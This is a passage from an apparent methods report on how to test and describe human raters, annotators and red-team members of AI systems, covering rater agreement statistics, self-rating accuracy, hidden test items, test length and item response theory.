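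Raters can agree less when the answers they judge are similar, even if their standards stay the same. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote scoring rubrics for 823 cases, two per case, and an AI scorer applied them to notes from seven versions of a medical note-taking system. As the system improved, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, while the rank correlation between scores from the two clinicians' rubrics fell from 0.47–0.57 to 0.38–0.43. The clinicians' views can't have drifted apart, because the rubrics hadn't changed, but the notes' scores had bunched together near the top of the scale.

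Agreement statistics such as kappa become almost meaningless when nearly every response gets the same rating. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) reports near-zero agreement on whether simulated patients kept to their script, because almost all of them did. If two raters each object to a different one of 100 responses, they agree on the other 98 but have a kappa of about -0.01.

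The psychiatrists' average harm ratings were between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, so bunching near the top of the scale probably lowered those correlations too. Bunching can't explain the ratings for boundaries, where A and C were 1.7 points apart on average.

Results from other fields are mixed. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) had six diabetes clinicians, with over ten years' experience each, rate answers to patients' questions. Their single-rater correlations ran from 0.087 to 0.324, almost the same range as the psychiatrists'. The lowest was for clinical accuracy, where one would expect differences in philosophy to matter least. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the average of five experts' ratings had correlations from 0.75 to 0.94. By the formula given earlier for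 the reliability of a track record, that is about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert, well above the psychiatrists' range. So experts can agree fairly well on clinical judgements, at least with some rubrics and some sets of answers.

### What evidence would separate the two readings

The most useful missing evidence is whether each psychiatrist agrees with their own earlier ratings. Jafari and colleagues had each person rate each answer only once, a limit they acknowledge. If C rated the same answers a month later and gave mostly the same scores, C's ratings would reflect a stable standard. If C's two sets of scores differed as much as scores differ between psychiatrists, much of the disagreement would be noise. I'd be surprised if C's scores for boundaries changed much, since C rarely gave anything but a 2.

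A rater could also apply a stable standard because they consistently misread the rubric, so researchers would need to rewrite the unclear items and repeat the ratings as well. If agreement rose sharply after two factual questions replaced the boundaries scale, the rubric caused most of the disagreement on that scale. If A and C then agreed about what an answer contained but still disagreed about whether it was acceptable, their values would differ. Adding some deliberately bad answers would show how much of the disagreement on the other scales came from bunched ratings.

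The claim about frameworks also needs to be tested with more psychiatrists. With only one psychiatrist per framework, the study can't separate the effect of the framework from that person's habits. The interviewers also asked the psychiatrists to explain their disagreements after the ratings, and people can give coherent reasons for choices they made on other grounds. A stronger study would recruit perhaps ten psychiatrists per framework, ask them to state their framework before rating, and check whether those who share one agree more with each other than with the rest. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking for such statements in future work, though mainly to label the ratings.

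More raters would also help identify which answers are contested. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) trained models on the split of opinion in a dataset where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. About ten people per item were enough for a model to learn roughly how opinion divides, but learning which items divide people most took 20 to 50. The numbers will differ for other tasks, but three raters are probably too few to measure disagreement on individual answers.

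### Closeness to the group

Organisers who can't wait for such studies still have to decide whose ratings to trust. They can use tasks with known answers to catch incompetent raters, but skill on those tasks may not carry over to contested ones. The seed questions in Cooke's model raise the same concern. Three other methods use only the ratings.

Proxy scores measure how close a person is to the group. In forecasting, the score is

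$$2(p - c)^2$$

where p is the person's probability and c is the group's combined forecast. Lower is better. If the group gives an event a 70% chance, someone who says 60% scores 0.02 and someone who says 20% scores 0.50, and the organiser knows both scores before anyone knows the outcome.

Forecasters whose predictions are closer to the group's tend to be more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a study in which 175 people predicted 11 events. The researchers split the events into sets of five and six in all 462 possible ways. On average, closeness to the group's predictions on one set had a correlation of 0.44 with accuracy on the other. In the larger Good Judgment Project data, the correlation was 0.52, even when closeness was measured using only each person's first forecast on a question.

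Proxy scores work because a crowd's average forecast is usually better than most individual forecasts, and they fail when the crowd is biased. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that the method may miss accurate people with unusual views. In the study of 11 events, it was slightly better at telling poor forecasters apart than at telling good ones apart. It may therefore be safer for finding careless raters than for choosing the best.

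When experts disagree, how skilled a rater looks also depends on who else is in the group. On boundaries, C's average rating was 1.55 points from the average of the other two psychiatrists, compared with 0.99 for A and 0.57 for B, so C would look like the worst rater. If the researchers had recruited two more psychiatrists who shared C's standard, A would probably have looked worst. Unlike a crowd's forecast, a group's view on whether a chatbot should have included a disclaimer can't be checked against later events.

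### Inferring accuracy from patterns of agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a statistical model that estimates each person's error rates when the true answers are unavailable. Their example was the compilation of patients' records. The calculation goes round in a loop:

1. Take a provisional answer for each item, for example the majority vote.
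2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of error.
3. Work out the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the model has estimated that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and that half of all answers are unsafe. The first rater calls an answer unsafe and the other two call it safe. If the raters' errors are independent, the odds that it is unsafe are

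$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 4$$

or four to one, an 80% chance. The best rater outvotes the other two, which could not happen with a simple majority.

The method fails when raters share a mistake. For example, if three of five raters believe that any answer with a crisis hotline number is safe, they will win the first vote even when the answer is unsafe. The model then counts them as accurate and the other two as error-prone, and each round can strengthen the mistake. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which uses a related approach to evaluate AI systems, assumes that raters are independent but acknowledges that this may not hold when they have correlated biases or influence each other. It adds that reliability estimates may be unstable with very few raters, and many AI papers have only three.

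Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that every item has one true answer. It can correct for a rater who is merely strict, because it can learn that this person's 2 is equivalent to other raters' 4. But if A and C disagree about what a chatbot ought to do, the model will still estimate a single true answer and treat departures from it as errors. It would produce a precise error rate for each psychiatrist, with no indication that the errors might be differences of opinion.

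### Discrimination and consistency

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index doesn't compare raters with each other at all. It measures how finely a person discriminates between different cases, relative to how inconsistently they treat the same case:

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

To calculate the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency, an organiser has each person rate every case at least twice. Discrimination is the variance of a person's average ratings for the cases, multiplied by the number of times they rated each case. Inconsistency is the variance of their repeated ratings of the same case, averaged across all cases. A good rater should have a high ratio.

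Suppose three raters score a bad answer, a middling one and a good one, then score them again a month later. The bad answer is the longest. The first rater judges the content, the second judges only length, and the third hardly distinguishes between the answers.

| Rater | Bad answer | Middling answer | Good answer | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges content | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 4 | 4.50 | 0.33 | 13.5 |
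| Judges length | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 6.17 | 0.17 | 37.0 |
| Hardly distinguishes | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first rater's average ratings are 1.5, 3 and 4.5, which have a variance of 2.25, and doubling that gives 4.50. The repeated ratings have variances of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.33.

The index correctly identifies the third rater as poor. But the second rater, who has the answers exactly backwards, scores almost three times as high as the first. Length is easier to judge consistently than content, which takes thought, so a rater who follows a simple wrong rule can score higher than one who honestly attempts a hard judgement.

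Weiss and colleagues tested whether the index could identify skilled people without using the right answers, on tasks where those answers were known. Among 20 students doing mental arithmetic, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.46. Among 12 experienced golfers putting at a target, it was 0.68, though closeness to the group's average correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.89. The students and golfers all knew what they were aiming for, but a safety rater might be aiming for the wrong thing, and the index would not reveal it.

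Short rating scales also make it easier for a person to give each answer the same rating both times. Inconsistency is then zero, and the ratio has no finite value. Raters may remember their first ratings, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

A rater's score also depends on which cases are chosen. C's ratings for boundaries would show very little discrimination, but if almost none of the 360 answers reminded users that they were talking to an AI, a careful rater with C's standard should have rated nearly all of them the same. A fair test would need answers with and without the reminder. C might then score high, and so might A, rating the same answers by a different standard.

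## Where does AI evaluation differ from the fields in which these findings were made?

The average correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and performance comes mostly from students, employees and athletes, many of whom regularly got marks or results. AI evaluators work under different conditions, most of which should make the correlation weaker. Few studies have compared self-rated with tested skill among AI evaluators, so estimates of the difference have to rely mostly on evidence from other fields.

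### Feedback

A rater who marks a chatbot's answer as safe usually hears nothing more about it. When a manager does give feedback, it's often about how closely the rater agrees with other raters. That can teach a rater to predict colleagues' verdicts without showing whether those verdicts are right. This lack of feedback on accuracy should weaken the link between self-ratings and skill. The evidence for this is indirect, because Zell and Krizan's averages compare different skills, such as speaking a language and spotting lies, rather than the same skill with and without feedback.

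Red-teamers are in a better position, since they can often see at once that an attack has worked. But they don't find out how many flaws they missed. In a competition with a public leaderboard, they might judge their rank quite accurately and still not know what share of the flaws they found.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) provide an example of self-assessment when people can see their results. They had adults finish games of Othello, where the player with more discs at the end wins. After two games without help, players' ratings of their own success correlated at 0.41 with their disc counts. That is higher than 0.29, but players only had to judge games they had just played, which is easier than judging their skill in general.

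### A narrow range of people

Organisers often choose professional evaluators for their qualifications or confidence, so the people on a panel differ less than the people who applied, which weakens the correlation between self-ratings and skill. If r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of self-ratings in the selected group divided by the spread among applicants, the correlation in the selected group is

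$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Halving the spread of self-ratings reduces a correlation of 0.29 to

$$r' = \frac{0.5 \times 0.29}{\sqrt{1 - 0.084 + 0.021}} \approx 0.15$$

The formula assumes that skill rises in a straight line with self-rating and varies equally around that line at every level. If applicants' self-ratings follow a bell curve, an organiser who accepts only the highest quarter roughly halves the spread of self-ratings.

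Selection can be useful even when the correlation inside the selected group is low. In this example, the people accepted are about 0.37 standard deviations more skilled than the average applicant. If an organiser accepted only people who rated themselves 5 out of 5, the organiser couldn't use self-ratings to tell them apart, but the group would still be somewhat more skilled than the people turned away.

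Recruitment can also raise the correlation. An open call may attract both beginners and specialists, and if this doubled the usual spread, a correlation of 0.29 would rise to about 0.52. If an organiser instead admits people for either a high self-rating or a high test score, everyone admitted with a low self-rating must have done well on the test, and the correlation within the group can even become negative.

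All this follows from the mathematics, but we mostly don't know how narrow the range is in AI evaluation, because papers seldom report how much their evaluators' self-ratings vary. Li and colleagues excluded people who agreed that they were skilled at the game, and found that the remaining self-ratings were only weakly related to later performance. They attribute part of this to the restricted range, but the self-rating question was also crude, and another of their measures of skill, a single unaided move, did little better.

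### Incentives

In an anonymous study, a participant gains nothing by choosing 5 instead of 3. On a recruitment form, that choice may decide who gets paid. The damage comes mainly from differences in how much people exaggerate. Suppose these differences are as large as the differences between people's honest ratings, and have nothing to do with either honest ratings or skill. The correlation then falls to

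$$\frac{0.29}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.21$$

The correlation between self-ratings and tested skill would fall further if less skilled people exaggerated more, which is plausible because they have more reason to. If the size of the exaggeration stayed the same, a correlation of -0.29 between exaggeration and skill would make the self-rating useless as a measure of skill.

These figures are hypothetical. Danilova and colleagues tested people who claimed to be programmers and found that false claims are a problem on paid platforms, but they didn't compare the same people's ratings with and without money at stake.

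Payment can also give people a reason to understate their skill. Li and colleagues told applicants in the consent form that skilled players couldn't take part, so anyone who wanted the paid session had such a reason. The researchers screened applicants by their self-reported skill and also excluded those who found the best first move and were more than moderately confident in it.

Paying people to rate themselves accurately may not stop them from overestimating their skill. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave participants 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and promised a bonus to those who closely estimated how many they had answered correctly. Participants still overestimated by almost four questions on average. The bonus was only 50 pence, so a larger one might have worked better. Participants also had no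 competing incentive to overrate themselves, whereas a job applicant who is paid for accuracy still has a reason to overstate their skill to get the job.

### Experience with older models

Evaluators gain their experience on particular models, which developers replace every few months. Someone who rates themselves highly because they could reliably spot errors in 2024 may be remembering errors that current models rarely make. This should make self-ratings and years of experience weaker signs of present skill, but nobody seems to have tested the same evaluators on successive models to measure the effect.

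Forecasters' past accuracy became much less informative from one season to the next, although the task had hardly changed. Self-ratings based on past success probably go out of date at least as quickly.

Research on programmers shows how quickly the effect of AI tools on people's work can change. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI. Ten of them returned for a second study that began in August 2025. In an update, METR (2026), the research organisation behind both studies, estimated that these ten took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more.

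METR considers the new estimate unreliable, mainly because developers who disliked working without AI declined to take part or did not submit the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The estimate therefore probably understates the speedup. The change reflects better tools at least as much as better developers. Even so, a developer's opinion in spring 2025 of how well they worked with AI may have been wrong by the end of the year.

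### Judging other people's work

Most self-ratings in the research are about doing something, such as programming or speaking a language, whereas a rater has to judge what someone or something else has done. Being good at a task doesn't necessarily make someone a good judge of it, although the two skills overlap. In Freitag and colleagues' study, for example, professional translators judged translations better than crowd workers did.

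Medical schools have long relied on practising doctors to judge students' work with patients. Berendonk, Stalmeijer and Schuwirth (2012), in *Expertise in performance assessment*, interviewed 17 teachers who assessed medical students at Maastricht University. The teachers thought an assessor had to know the subject, and doubted that a checklist or half an hour of training could make up for not knowing it. One objected to a dietician assessing how well a student examined a patient's mental state.

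The teachers also said that assessors had to know what a student could be expected to know at each stage, as well as the subject itself. One experienced teacher was still unsure what to expect. A rater has a similar problem when deciding whether an incomplete answer is good enough. A specialist may mark down an answer for leaving out details that only another specialist would need. Many teachers felt that experience alone didn't make someone a good assessor, and the most useful training they described was practice followed by comments from colleagues.

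These are assessors' opinions, and Berendonk and colleagues didn't measure anyone's accuracy. *Adapting the McMaster-Ottawa scale and developing behavioral anchors for assessing performance* describes a more direct test at the University of Southern California. Researchers assigned each of 16 students a performance to act out that was below, at or above the expected level, and 15 teaching staff tried to identify the level. Because the levels were assigned in advance, there was a right answer for each student.

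| Level the student acted out | Judgements | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below expected | 75 | 45% |
| At expected | 75 | 72% |
| Above expected | 90 | 64% |
| All levels | 240 | 61% |

Guessing would give about 33%. The staff did worst at recognising poor performances, and one of them missed all five. If AI raters have the same weakness, they will tend to pass the answers that are most important to catch in a safety evaluation. However, some students may not have acted their parts convincingly, which would make the staff look worse than they were.

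Individual scores ranged from 38% to 81%, but luck alone would produce almost as wide a range if all 15 people had the same 61% chance of being right about each student. The test showed that the staff as a group made many mistakes, but it was far too short to rank them by skill.

Other research in medical education shows that assessors' backgrounds affect their standards. In *Interprofessional assessment of medical students' competences*, nurses rated students higher than supervisors and residents did on all seven aspects of competence. *Better together* (Wong, Gormley and colleagues, 2023) lists assessors' beliefs about the purpose of an assessment and their expectations of students among the possible causes of inconsistent judgements. These studies didn't test how good the assessors were at the work itself, so they don't provide a correlation between skill at the work and skill at judging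 it.

The likely effect on self-ratings can still be worked out for an assumed value. Suppose that chemists' self-ratings correlate at 0.29 with how well they do chemistry, and that this correlates at 0.5 with how well they judge other people's chemistry. If the self-rating carries no other information about judging, it correlates with judging at only

$$0.29 \times 0.5 \approx 0.15$$

An organiser could instead ask people how good they are at judging. That is a better question, but many people have had little chance to find out.

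### Misjudging work done with AI

Evaluators increasingly use AI, with or without permission, so a self-rating could describe what they can do alone or with a chatbot. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI has separated people's output from their competence, because a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. Someone who judges their own skill by their recent work may therefore be counting the chatbot's skill as their own.

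The best-known evidence that people misjudge their work with AI comes from a study of software developers by Becker and colleagues. Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. A likely reason for the mistake is that they could see how long a task took with AI, but not how long it would have taken without it. Unfamiliarity with the projects doesn't explain it, because they had known them for five years on average.

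This is an error in the group's average, so it doesn't show whether the developers who thought they had gained the most actually gained more than the others. The developers were also judging a tool rather than their own skill, and a developer could be wrong about how much time AI saves and still know quite well how good their code is.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast, but reported gains in the value of their work were smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. The typical respondent also estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Becker and colleagues found a slowdown during that period, though the two groups did different work and the survey question was about value rather than time.

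METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them overcorrect. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

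Fernandes and colleagues compared people's estimates with their scores on the 20 logic questions. In the first study, everyone used ChatGPT and accurate estimates earned no bonus. In the second, accurate estimates earned a bonus, and one group worked without AI.

| Group | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
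| Second study, with AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people with it, although Aalto University titled its press article about the research *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. AI improved people's scores, and their estimates rose by about the same amount. Fernandes and colleagues did find a larger bias with AI when they compared their first group with 3,543 people whom other researchers had tested without it. The comparison within the second study is fairer because both groups were recruited the same way and offered the same bonus.

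People using AI could still rank themselves to some extent. In the first study, their estimates correlated with their scores at 0.32, close to Zell and Krizan's average. But participants made these estimates after the task, when they knew which questions they had found difficult.

Self-rated knowledge of AI was much less informative. In a questionnaire, the same participants rated their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it. These ratings correlated with their scores at -0.06, 0.06 and 0.06. People who claimed more technical understanding also overestimated their scores by more (a correlation of 0.21). The questionnaire measured how much people thought they knew, so a general tendency to rate oneself highly would produce the same result. Aalto University instead describes it as AI literacy leading to overconfidence.

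Skill with AI may also have had little effect on test scores. About 59% of participants relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so many people got similar scores whatever their ability. In the second study, the standard deviation was 2.4 points with AI and 3.6 without it. If AI also makes evaluators' work more alike, predicting who will do best becomes harder.

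Results with AI can be a poor guide to ability without it. Li and colleagues gave one group of Othello players a chatbot for the first game and then took it away. Among the 97 players who finished every game, those who did better with help tended to do worse without it (correlation of -0.31). The chatbot could supply the best moves, so players could do well without learning anything. On the later games, this group rated its success higher than players who had never had help rated theirs (2.95 compared with 2.51 out of 7), but its scores were not significantly better.

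*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a similar finding from education: students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model later did worse in an exam without it, but didn't recognise that they had. Asking people how much they use AI may not help, because *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants used AI on simple tasks significantly more often than people had predicted.

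### Teachers' knowledge of AI

*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of self-rated and tested AI skill. It uses answers from 288 practising and trainee schoolteachers in Taiwan, who rated themselves from 1 to 5 on statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks" and took a multiple-choice test about using AI in class. One question asked which of four tasks needed a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied.

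The table shows how each kind of self-rating correlated with each part of the test.

| Self-rating | Understanding concepts | Evaluating what AI can do | Practical and ethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Use | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evaluation | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Ethics | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The average correlation in the table is about 0.15, half of what Zell and Krizan found. Unreliable test scores explain only a little of this, because correcting for them would raise even the highest correlation to no more than about 0.3. Correlating the total of all the self-ratings with the total test score would probably give a somewhat higher figure than the average, since totals are more reliable than their parts.

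Teachers' self-ratings on a particular skill did not predict that skill especially well. Those who rated themselves highly on evaluating AI did slightly better on concepts than on evaluation. One possible reason is that the ratings mostly reflected general confidence with technology. Another is that some statements described attitudes rather than skills. A careful teacher might agree that they are "always cautious about the misuse of AI technology" and still know very little about AI.

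Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also sorted the teachers into types, and found a type that overestimated itself, but only among teachers with earlier training in AI. This does not show that the training made them overconfident. The researchers had standardised all the scores, so "overestimating" meant only that a teacher's self-rating was higher, relative to other teachers, than their test score. They also sorted the trained and untrained teachers separately, which makes the types hard to compare.

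The participants were teachers, and the test measured knowledge rather than work with a chatbot, so the 0.15 figure may not apply to professional evaluators. Still, it suggests that answers to a question like "How skilled are you with AI?" are even less reliable than most self-ratings.

### Screening with a task

Li and colleagues wanted participants who could use a chatbot competently. They cited the study of teachers as a reason not to rely on self-assessment, and instead asked applicants to write a single prompt. The prompt had to get an AI system to produce a three-year plan for Julie, a fictional maker of cooking videos who has 1.2 million followers, works four days a week and wants to publish a cookbook.

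Three language models graded each prompt from 1 to 4. A vague request that left out most of Julie's situation got 1, and a clear prompt that covered essentially all of it got 3, which was the pass mark. A 4 also required a technique such as specifying the format or telling the system to check its work. To test the graders, one researcher scored 34 prompts from an earlier version of the task. The models' average correlated with the researcher's scores at 0.83. Their rounded grades matched the researcher's exactly for 59% of the prompts and were within one point for 97%.

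The task has advantages over a self-rating. It took applicants about two minutes and produced something the researchers could examine. People who had never thought about how good their prompts were could still show whether they could write a prompt.

It is less certain how well the task selected skilled users. The check on the graders shows that they roughly shared one person's idea of a good prompt, but not that people who write such prompts get better results. Li and colleagues used the task only as quality control and admitted only people who passed, so they couldn't compare those people with the ones who failed. An applicant could also have asked a chatbot to write the prompt.

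As a work sample, the screening task also tested a different use of the chatbot from the main task. Planning Julie's career rewards a long, detailed prompt, while the Othello players mostly wrote short messages during a game. One player sent the chatbot "[W]here?!" and then "now?" four times, and narrowly won. The more often players asked directly for moves, the better they tended to do while they had the chatbot (a correlation of 0.38).

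### What should still carry over

The figure of 0.29 probably doesn't carry over exactly to a panel of professional evaluators. A narrow range of skill, competition for paid work and lack of feedback all tend to lower it. It will usually be lower still if evaluators are asked about their skill at doing a job but the task is to judge how well the job was done. These effects overlap, so they can't just be multiplied together. An open red-teaming competition could be an exception, because it has a wide range of entrants and visible results.

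The correlation between self-rated and tested skill will probably be positive in most groups of AI evaluators, as all twelve correlations were among the teachers. Self-ratings can therefore still help an organiser decide whom to test first, though less reliably when applicants know that the highest ratings will be rewarded.

The advantage of tests over self-ratings should carry over to AI evaluation better than any particular figure. People do similarly on similar tasks because the tasks need much the same knowledge and effort, and that should be as true of judging chatbot answers as of forecasting elections. Some of the problems in this section also affect test scores. If a work sample correlates with performance at 0.5 among all applicants, the correlation falls to about 0.28 in a selected group with half the spread of scores. That is still almost twice the 0.15 for self-ratings under the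 same conditions.

Tests will also go out of date as models change, and they are hard to write where experts disagree about the right answer. But they don't require raters to know how skilled they are, and raters who get no feedback have had little chance to learn that.

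## How should evaluators, annotators and red-team members be tested and described?

The best way to find out whether someone can do an evaluation job is to give them a sample of it and score the result. A report can then give the score alongside the person's background and list the untested abilities. A useful test is long enough to be informative, hard to cheat on, and fair to people who disagree with whoever wrote it.

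### A profile with four entries

Readers can't tell from the word "expert" which abilities a person has or how anyone knows. A report could give a short skill profile instead, with separate entries for domain knowledge, judging skill, experience with AI systems and consistency, and label the evidence for each as self-reported, documented or tested.

| Entry | Self-reported | Documented | Tested |
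|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | "I know virology well" | Degree certificate | Score on questions about the subject |
| Judging skill | "I'm good at spotting errors" | Record of work as an examiner | Share of known errors caught, and of sound answers wrongly rejected |
| Experience with AI systems | "I use chatbots every day" | Logs from earlier projects | Score on a short task with the current model |
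| Consistency | "I always apply the same standard" | Quality checks from earlier projects | Match between first and second ratings of the same items |

An entry can have more than one mark, and "not tested" is an acceptable entry. Tested entries also need a date and the name of the model, because skill at judging one model's answers may not carry over to the next model's. The profile draws on several of Hoffman's five classes of method. Combining measures helps most when their errors are partly different, as they should be here.

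Filling in the profile for *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, shows a typical gap, since none of its requirements for evaluators tests judging skill. *ProactBench* recruited people through Prolific to check an AI judge's verdicts. They needed an undergraduate degree, English as a first language, and at least 100 earlier submissions with an approval rate of 95% or more. They also needed a Prolific label for AI annotation experience, which is self-reported. The approval rate is documented, but it mainly shows that earlier clients accepted the person's work.

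*ADAPTS* (2026), a study of AI ratings of psychiatric symptoms, tested its clinical raters for consistency. They had to reach an intraclass correlation of at least 0.8 before data collection began, and they took part in weekly checks to stop their standards from drifting. The test measures agreement between raters, so it can't rule out shared mistakes, but it is much more informative than a list of their licences.

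### Building a work sample for raters

A work sample should use items from the job itself, so a rater who will judge a current model's medical advice should be tested on that model's medical advice. A good sample includes borderline cases, repeated items and hidden items with known answers.

Hidden items look like ordinary work, but the organiser knows the right verdict. The organiser can easily make one by planting an error in a sound answer, such as a tenfold mistake in a dose. The sample also needs sound answers, and the organiser should score the two kinds separately. If only a tenth of the answers are bad, a rater who passes everything is right 90% of the time without catching any errors.

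*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing annotators with hidden items that have near-certain answers and the same format as the rest of the work. The researchers tested 90 annotators with both realistic comparisons of two AI answers and attention checks, which contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all the realistic items right were more accurate on the ordinary work than those who missed any, and this gap was larger than the corresponding gap for attention checks.

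To find items for testing raters quickly, Liu and colleagues let an AI model trained on human preferences pick the comparisons it was most certain about. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label over 90% of the time for the tenth of comparisons with the highest certainty. This is a quick way to catch careless raters. It's less suitable for finding the best raters because the items are mostly easy, and it will miss errors that the model can't detect.

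Hidden items fail if something other than the content gives away the answer. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes test items whose answers people could guess from the file's data without watching the video. With those items in use, viewers rated lightly compressed video an average of 1.9 points worse than the original. The redesigned items rejected 38.8% of submissions, and the difference shrank to 0.1 points. The remaining participants passed a second hidden set, not used for screening, 97.5% of the time. Planted errors in AI answers could have a similar weakness if, for example, the altered answers are always slightly longer.

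If raters will see an AI system's verdicts while they work, their test should include some wrong ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos first on their own and then with AI scores in view. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the AI scores by at least two points to see whether the experts would notice. They left out cases where the experts' own consensus was unclear.

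Repeated items measure whether a person gives the same verdict twice. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) included five videos with known scores in the first half of each session and repeated five videos that the person had already rated in the second half. This simple layout would suit AI raters too, though a gap of several days would be better, since people may remember what they said an hour ago.

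Borderline cases are items on which qualified people still disagree after a careful look. They shouldn't count towards a pass mark, but they can show where a rater draws the line and whether the rater notices that the case is difficult.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a selection process in which every candidate for a panel completes exercises on pre-scored and ambiguous cases. The organisers assess how thorough and disciplined the candidate's reasoning is, and say they don't check whether the answers match their own. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues work for or with Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from experts' standards, so they are describing their own method.

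Judging the reasoning is sensible for ambiguous cases, where a match would prove little. But someone has to grade the reasoning, and articulate people may score higher than their skill warrants, as they could on Anthropic's application form for red-teamers. For pre-scored cases, it makes sense to count the right answers as well. Goldfarb and colleagues give no pass rate for the exercises, and they describe the people who labelled their reference set by tenure and decades of experience. They report that pairs of experts applied the finished standards fairly consistently, with alphas from 0.65 to 0.83 on new cases. This agreement is evidence for the standards, but it doesn't show that the exercises picked the right people.

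### How many items a test needs

Short tests are very noisy. If a rater is right with probability p on each of n items, the standard error of their score (its typical distance from their true accuracy) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rater who is right 80% of the time, the standard error of the test score is about 9 percentage points with 20 items and 4 points with 100. An organiser might set the pass mark at 75%, aiming to accept raters whose true accuracy is 80% and reject those at 70%.

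| Items | Standard error at 80% | 70% rater passes | 80% rater fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 points | 42% | 20% |
| 60 | 5 points | 24% | 13% |
| 100 | 4 points | 16% | 9% |

Strict cut-offs on short tests can remove many good people. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), at least a fifth of each annotator's judgements were on hidden test questions, and the organisers removed anyone who failed more than a set share, such as 20%. Applied after 20 test questions, a 20% limit would remove someone with a true accuracy of 80% about 37% of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 90% about 4% of the time.

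Standard errors describe one person's score. To know how well a test ranks a group, we need its reliability. The earlier formula for forecasters' track records, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, also predicts what happens when we lengthen a test with similar items. If a 20-item test has a reliability of 0.5, tripling its length would raise the reliability to

$$\frac{3 \times 0.5}{1 + 2 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

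at 60 items. Reaching 0.9 would take 180 items, so the returns diminish quickly. Reliability also depends on who takes the test. A reliability of 0.5 with a standard error of 9 points means that the raters' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the organiser had already removed the weak raters and halved that spread, the same 20 items would have a reliability of only 0.2.

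Published rules of thumb for the number of test questions vary a lot. Liu and colleagues suggest a few tens of hidden items, or up to a hundred. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule that the number should equal the square root of the number of labels a person provides, or 20 for someone who labels 400 answers. That rule comes from research on estimating workers' quality so that their labels can be combined. Twenty questions may be enough for that, but reporting a person's accuracy requires more.

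### Item response theory

Percentages are hard to compare when people judge different items. A rater who gets 80% on subtle errors is probably better than one who gets 80% on obvious ones. Item response theory deals with this by estimating each person's skill and each item's difficulty together, on one scale. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the common two-parameter version, in which the probability of a right answer is

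$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the person's skill, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates skilled people from unskilled ones. With a = 1, a rater with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Software finds the values that best fit everyone's answers. People can guess right half the time on pass-or-fail items, so the model needs an extra term for guessing on those items.

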